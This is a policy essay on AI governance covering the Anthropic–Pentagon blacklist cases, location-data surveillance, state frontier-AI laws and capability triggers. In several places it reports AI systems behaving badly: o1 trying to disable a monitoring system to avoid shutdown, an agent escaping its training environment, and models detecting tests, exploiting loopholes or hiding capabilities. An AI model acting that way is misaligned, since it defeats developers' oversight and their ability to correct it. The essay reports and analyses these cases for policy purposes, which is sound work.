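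In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government no longer relied on the warning. Lin also noted that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could blacklist Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

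The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the defence secretary's job included weighing the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, he had stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability alone cannot justify singling out Anthropic, because the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other such models. The designation therefore depends heavily on the Pentagon's claim that it could not trust the company.

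Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request.

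The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The lawsuits concern how the government treated a supplier, so they will not settle whether an agency may use AI to analyse location data it has bought.

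### Contracts as a substitute for law

Without a statute, much of the protection against such analysis comes from the terms on which AI companies sell their models. These terms protect people only to the extent that the supplier can see what its customer is doing. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or enforce its limits technically. This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, but it also meant that the company had to trust the Pentagon to keep its word. The phone carriers had similarly relied on their customers' promises, and Securus and LocateUrCell broke those promises unnoticed.

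OpenAI says it can do better because it runs the models on its own cloud service, uses software to detect forbidden uses and involves security-cleared staff. Such monitoring can work: Hussain recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored protests. Confronting the Pentagon would be harder, since OpenAI would have to accuse a powerful customer and perhaps end a valuable contract. The people whose movements the Pentagon had analysed probably could not enforce the contract themselves, and most would never learn of the breach.

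The public can see only part of the arrangement. OpenAI published several clauses, which let critics find the gap for purchased data and helped narrow it within days. But Laperruque points out that the government has never publicly explained why it thinks buying location data complies with the Fourth Amendment. A supplier that accepts "all lawful purposes" may be agreeing to a legal interpretation it has not read. OpenAI and the Pentagon can also change their terms without a public vote.

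One company's refusal doesn't prevent other companies from supplying the government. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. An agency could also run a model that anyone can download, with no supplier to object. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies have more reason to agree, at least while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands.

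### Who should set the limits

The government's supporters object to suppliers setting these limits at all, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But the institute quotes him as arguing that a company cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

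This is a serious argument. A Pentagon official said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call. A supplier could also set limits that serve its own interests, such as forbidding an agency to use its model to investigate the supplier's industry.

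Anthropic's limits did not amount to a veto, however, as long as the Pentagon could buy from another company. Amodei acknowledged that military decisions belong to the government and offered to help it switch providers. The objection would be stronger against a company whose model had no substitute.

Thayer's argument also applies to Congress, whose members are elected too. Since Congress has not closed the data broker loophole, officials in the agencies that want the data decide what is lawful, often in secret. The case for democratic control therefore supports a statute more than it supports "all lawful uses". A warrant requirement for purchased location data would apply to every agency, whichever company's model it used, and its enforcement would not depend on suppliers refusing orders.

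## How far the record guides action on other forecast AI harms

A warrant rule for purchased location data would deal with familiar data, sellers and buyers. Other forecast harms from advanced AI have less in common with phone tracking. Some researchers and AI companies fear that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, attack computer systems without human direction, or escape its developer's control. The history of phone tracking is evidence of how American companies and officials respond to warnings, but not of how likely these harms are. Its usefulness for governing AI depends on how closely the position of those companies and officials now resembles their position in 2000.

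### What has stayed the same

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, may exceed human ability. The limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

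The wireless trade association CTIA did something similar in 2000 when it asked the FCC for location privacy rules. Both requests had a commercial motive. CTIA expected customers to avoid location services they did not trust, and OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of its closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost".

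But CTIA sent its request to an agency that could have made the rules binding, whereas OpenAI's post calls mainly for agreement among developers. The post does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty. The Canadian technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". His criticism is fair to the post as it stands, though one company can hardly set a limit for its rivals.

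OpenAI did suggest a measure, perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means better prediction. A model that gives every word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

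Using perplexity as the yardstick could repeat a mistake Congress made in 1999, when it wrote a consent law that covered carriers but not apps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training and from giving it more computing power while it works. Neither has to lower the model's perplexity, so the yardstick could miss these improvements. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic (2026) made a similar objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and added that developers could easily game the measure.

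One reason to settle such definitions early is that an industry that wants rules now may dispute their meaning once it faces fines. CTIA asked for clear rules in 2000, but in 2024 it argued that its members could not have known what the law covered.

Officials are also still wary of constraining a young market, the reason the FCC gave in 2002. In September 2026, the White House published an accord in which six companies promised to improve their own safety controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". State legislators have been much less hesitant. In 2025 they introduced over 1,200 AI bills, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Phone tracking prompted no comparable legislative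 response around 2000.

Companies still hold most of the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored major developers on openness in 2024. They averaged 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for their models' effects on society. Unlike the carriers that sold location data, AI companies publish some alarming results. OpenAI disclosed that its o1 model tried to disable a monitoring system in 5% of trials in which it believed that pursuing its goal would get it shut down. Still, developers choose which tests to run and how much to report.

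The government buys AI as well as location data, and its dispute with Anthropic showed that it can press a supplier to remove limits. It could also use its position as a large customer to demand more safety. OpenAI's own plan for a federal framework included a "procurement gate", a condition on selling to the government, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Federal agencies had the same leverage over location brokers but bought the data without insisting on verified consent.

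### What is different

The case for early rules is much stronger for a harm like an engineered epidemic than it was for location data. The location trade hurt people one at a time, over years, so even a late rule would spare later victims. If the trade did $1 billion of harm a year, a ban after seven years would come too late for $7 billion but would prevent the losses of every later year. An engineered epidemic could do most of its damage before a legislature met. Penalties would not undo the deaths, and no company could pay for losses on that scale.

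This argument does not cover every AI harm. Harms from voice-cloning fraud and biased hiring software build up case by case, as location harms did, and legislators can learn from the early cases if victims find out what happened.

Some decisions about AI are also harder to reverse. A broker can delete its own files, though not the copies it has sold. A developer that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot recall it. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove such a model's safeguards more easily and run it without being monitored. A rule adopted after the release would be too late for that model, which is another reason to act early.

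AI is also easier to inspect because fewer firms are involved. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it, and a regulator can inspect a dozen developers. By contrast, netzpolitik.org linked one sample of location data to about 40,000 apps. In this respect AI resembles the phone business of 2002, when a few licensed carriers held most location data, and the chance to regulate while firms are few may be just as brief. Bommasani and colleagues note that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen. As more firms become able to build dangerous models, inspecting them all will get harder.

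Concentration therefore makes early rules more practical, but it may also make them less likely to pass. On Mancur Olson's account, a few rich companies with a lot at stake are the kind of group that organises well.

Experts disagree far more about AI, and this difference weakens the case most. In 2000 nobody disputed that phones connected to towers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, some experts think the most serious AI risks are decades away, while others think they could harm whole societies within months. An early AI rule is therefore more likely to be a response to a false alarm.

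The size of the possible harm offsets some of this doubt. A rule is worth its cost if the chance that the alarm is correct exceeds the cost divided by the harm the rule would prevent. For a $30 million rule that would prevent $50 million of harm, that chance must be above 60%. If the rule would prevent $10 billion of harm, the chance need only be above 0.3%. But this arithmetic can justify a rule against any disaster described as large enough, however thin the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such numbers. A legislator should at least ask for evidence that the harm could happen the way forecasters describe. The shutdown tests on o1 are evidence of that kind, though they do not show how often a model would resist its developer outside a test.

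AI is also changing faster than location tracking did. In the federal record on location tracking, the shortest delay from the first documented use to a binding limit was seven years. At the end of 2026, ChatGPT had been public for four years. Bengio and colleagues reported that, within a year, the coding tasks an AI agent could reliably complete had grown from those that take a programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour, and agents have improved a great deal since then. This speed makes it more important to act soon and riskier to rely on detailed rules, which could be obsolete by the time they take effect.

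### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. More than 100 independent experts contributed to their assessment, which takes no position on what governments should do.

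Collingridge worried that a technology would become hard to control once people depended on it. The evidence dilemma is similar, but it also concerns harm that happens while action is delayed. Collingridge's worry fits the app trade, which became entrenched. Harm during the delay matters more for a sudden catastrophe, which could happen before the technology was entrenched.

Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for software vulnerabilities, but for some future risks it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A legislature therefore faces a mild version of the dilemma over voice-cloning fraud and a severe one over loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

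They judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control in this sense. The agent that escaped at OpenAI in September 2026 does not clearly contradict that judgment, since the company was able to pause its work, but it shows how quickly such an assessment can need revision.

Waiting may not produce better evidence. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so tests could miss a dangerous capability. Phones did not pose this problem, because a regulator could have measured what an app was transmitting.

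Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is itself a reason to adopt rules that produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, likewise says that reporting by the leading developers would greatly help research on shared risks.

### The cases in California's report

Governor Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani and colleagues looked for ways to act before a harm is certain, using three main historical cases.

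The first is the internet, whose designers built it for a small community that trusted each other. Researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that was meant to count the machines on the network but spread out of control, compromising 5–10% of them within a day. He was convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the weaknesses he exposed remained as the internet became a commercial network. This history supports the view that early design choices are hard to undo.

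Tobacco companies, by contrast, hid their own research confirming that smoking was harmful and paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". It also overrode stronger action by the states, such as a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packets. A weak early rule can be worse than none if it blocks better ones, and a weak federal AI law that replaced state laws could have the same effect. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years, but this came decades too late for many smokers.

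Energy companies also knew more than they admitted. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have given governments the evidence earlier.

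All three dangers turned out to be real, so these cases do not show how often early warnings are wrong. The tobacco and energy cases also differ from the most disputed AI forecasts because the companies were concealing evidence that already existed. Bommasani and colleagues accept that AI companies may have other motives, and they do not argue for or against any particular law. These cases support compulsory disclosure and outside checks much better than they support bans.

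The report also gives shorter examples of successful regulation. US regulators can approve a pesticide conditionally and reassess it later, which is close to the correctable decisions Collingridge wanted. Building codes improved through trial and error, a method that works only when society can survive the errors. Nearly a decade passed between Volvo's first three-point seat belt in 1959 and a federal requirement for seat belts in new cars. In 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them, but hardly anyone objects today. People can evidently get used to a safeguard as well as to an intrusion, so early opposition to a rule is weak evidence that it will fail.

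### Present AI rules against the failures in the location record

New York, California, Illinois and the White House have adopted measures aimed at the most advanced AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the Illinois law.

| Measure | In force | Main duties | Independent audit |
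|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two states' | Every year from 2028 |
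| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Set up safety teams, technical controls and board reviews | Auditor hired by 31 December, with no date for finishing |

Congress left "location" undefined in 1999. California's legislators defined their terms more carefully in SB 53. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it defines catastrophic risk as the chance that a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

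The definition of a reportable incident is less reassuring, because it may leave out the near misses that a regulator most needs to hear about. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, a model's misbehaviour generally counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably doubt whether an agent's harmless escape met that standard.

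**Actors out of scope.** The 1999 law did not cover apps. The California and New York laws place their fullest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold spares start-ups, but it could miss a small firm with a dangerous model or a company that modifies another developer's released model. The White House accord covers only its signatories. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

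**Late discovery.** T-Mobile learned around July 2017 that LocateUrCell was misusing its data, about ten months before the first press reports on the location trade. A 72-hour reporting rule would have gotten a formal report to the FCC that summer. But a deadline helps only if somebody acts on the report, and the FCC did not act on what it already knew in 2017. A deadline also does not help with incidents the company has not noticed, and outsiders found all three abuses at T-Mobile and Sprint.

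Audits are a better answer to that problem, so the Illinois law fills the most important gap, although its first audits are more than a year away. Their quality will depend on what the auditors check; T-Mobile's own risk assessments, for example, missed the abuse of its data. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that the audits in OpenAI's federal plan depend on groundwork the plan does not mention. The White House accord has a similar problem, because companies must hire their auditors by 31 December but need not have minimum standards for their technical controls until 31 January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They may therefore choose auditors before settling what the auditors should measure them against.

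**Late or small penalties.** The RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company above the law's revenue threshold. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have allowed $10 million, but the legislature agreed to the lower figure in negotiations with the governor. SB 53 also caps fines at $1 million per violation. The size of total fines will depend largely on what counts as one violation. The FCC reached its $196 million total by counting each company with access to a carrier's data as a separate violation.

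California's attorney general enforces SB 53 by suing, so the state will probably avoid the kind of dispute that left carriers free not to pay the FCC's fines. But only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, whereas the Illinois biometric law lets the people affected sue.

**Voluntary promises.** Carriers relied on contracts and industry guidelines that nobody verified. The White House accord is also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no dates until December. Under the new schedule, each company has until 31 December to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it should have minimum standards and "aim to" convene a committee of independent directors to review compliance. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*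 (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

These promises are more specific than the carriers' were, and the public can see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. A broken public promise can also give the FTC grounds for a deception case, as it did against Nomi. SB 53 goes further by legally requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But developers still write these frameworks themselves, and can change them as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

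### Triggers set in advance

A trigger set in advance is a duty that takes effect automatically when a stated capability or event is observed. It is a middle course between acting on a forecast and waiting for the harm. Legislators write the duty now, but companies bear most of its cost only if the warning sign appears. People who disagree about a forecast can agree on a trigger because sceptics expect it never to take effect, and so to cost little, while those who are worried are protected if they turn out to be right.

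AI companies already write such triggers for themselves, and 12 of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Anthropic's February 2025 policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic said then that its next model might well reach that threshold. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The arrangement worked as intended, but Anthropic itself had written the trigger, run the tests and judged the results.

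A legal version would divide these jobs. The following rule is invented.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability observed | Access to the model raises novices' success at a harmless laboratory task, chosen to resemble steps in making a weapon, by 15 percentage points or more |
| Duty that follows | The developer may not release the model for download, must block dangerous requests and must protect the model from theft |
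| Who checks | A laboratory that the regulator chooses and a levy on developers pays for |

Suppose the laboratory gives 50 novices the model and another 50 only a search engine. Nine succeed with the model and five without it, a difference of eight percentage points. That is below the trigger, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about six points worse with the model to 22 points better. The laboratory therefore can't tell from this test whether the model meets the trigger.

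The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer has no new duties if the regulator must show that the model meets the trigger, but the duties apply if the developer must rule that out, as Anthropic required of itself. Putting the burden on the developer also gives it a reason to pay for better evidence. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about four to 12 points, and the developer would be free of the duties. When the burden is on the regulator, a developer does better with small, inconclusive tests.

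A trigger might have helped with location data too. In 2002 Congress could have imposed a consent and deletion duty on any company once it held the locations of a million phones. This would not have required predicting apps or advertising auctions, but companies would have had to report their holdings from the start so that someone could tell when they reached the threshold.

The main objection to triggers is that companies will change them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's position is reasonable, because one company's restraint achieves less once the danger is on the market. But if every developer reserves that right, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them, which is a good reason to put triggers in law.

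Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to provide ways to update thresholds, and even to replace the metric they are based on, because the technology changes. A legislature could let the regulator revise a threshold after public notice but forbid any change that would benefit a model already in testing.

A company or agency can also say that a trigger has not been met. A developer may interpret a borderline result in its own favour, which an outside laboratory can address. It may also test less so that it has nothing to report, which a fixed schedule of tests can address. Finally, a model may appear less capable than it is if it recognises the test, and nobody has a dependable solution to this problem.

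The trigger may also come too late if a model gains a dangerous ability between tests, so it could be set below the danger point. Google does this with an "early warning" threshold. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed that threshold in 2025 because of its skill at cyberattacks, but had not reached the level that Google considers critical. An early trigger will produce more false alarms, so it should bring only light duties, such as more frequent tests. A ban on release should apply only at a higher threshold.

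Like the Illinois biometric law, legal triggers have the political advantage of staying in force unless opponents win a vote to change them. Opponents sometimes win such votes. Colorado enacted a law on biased AI decisions in May 2024, but as of March 2026 the state had postponed its main provisions until at least that June.
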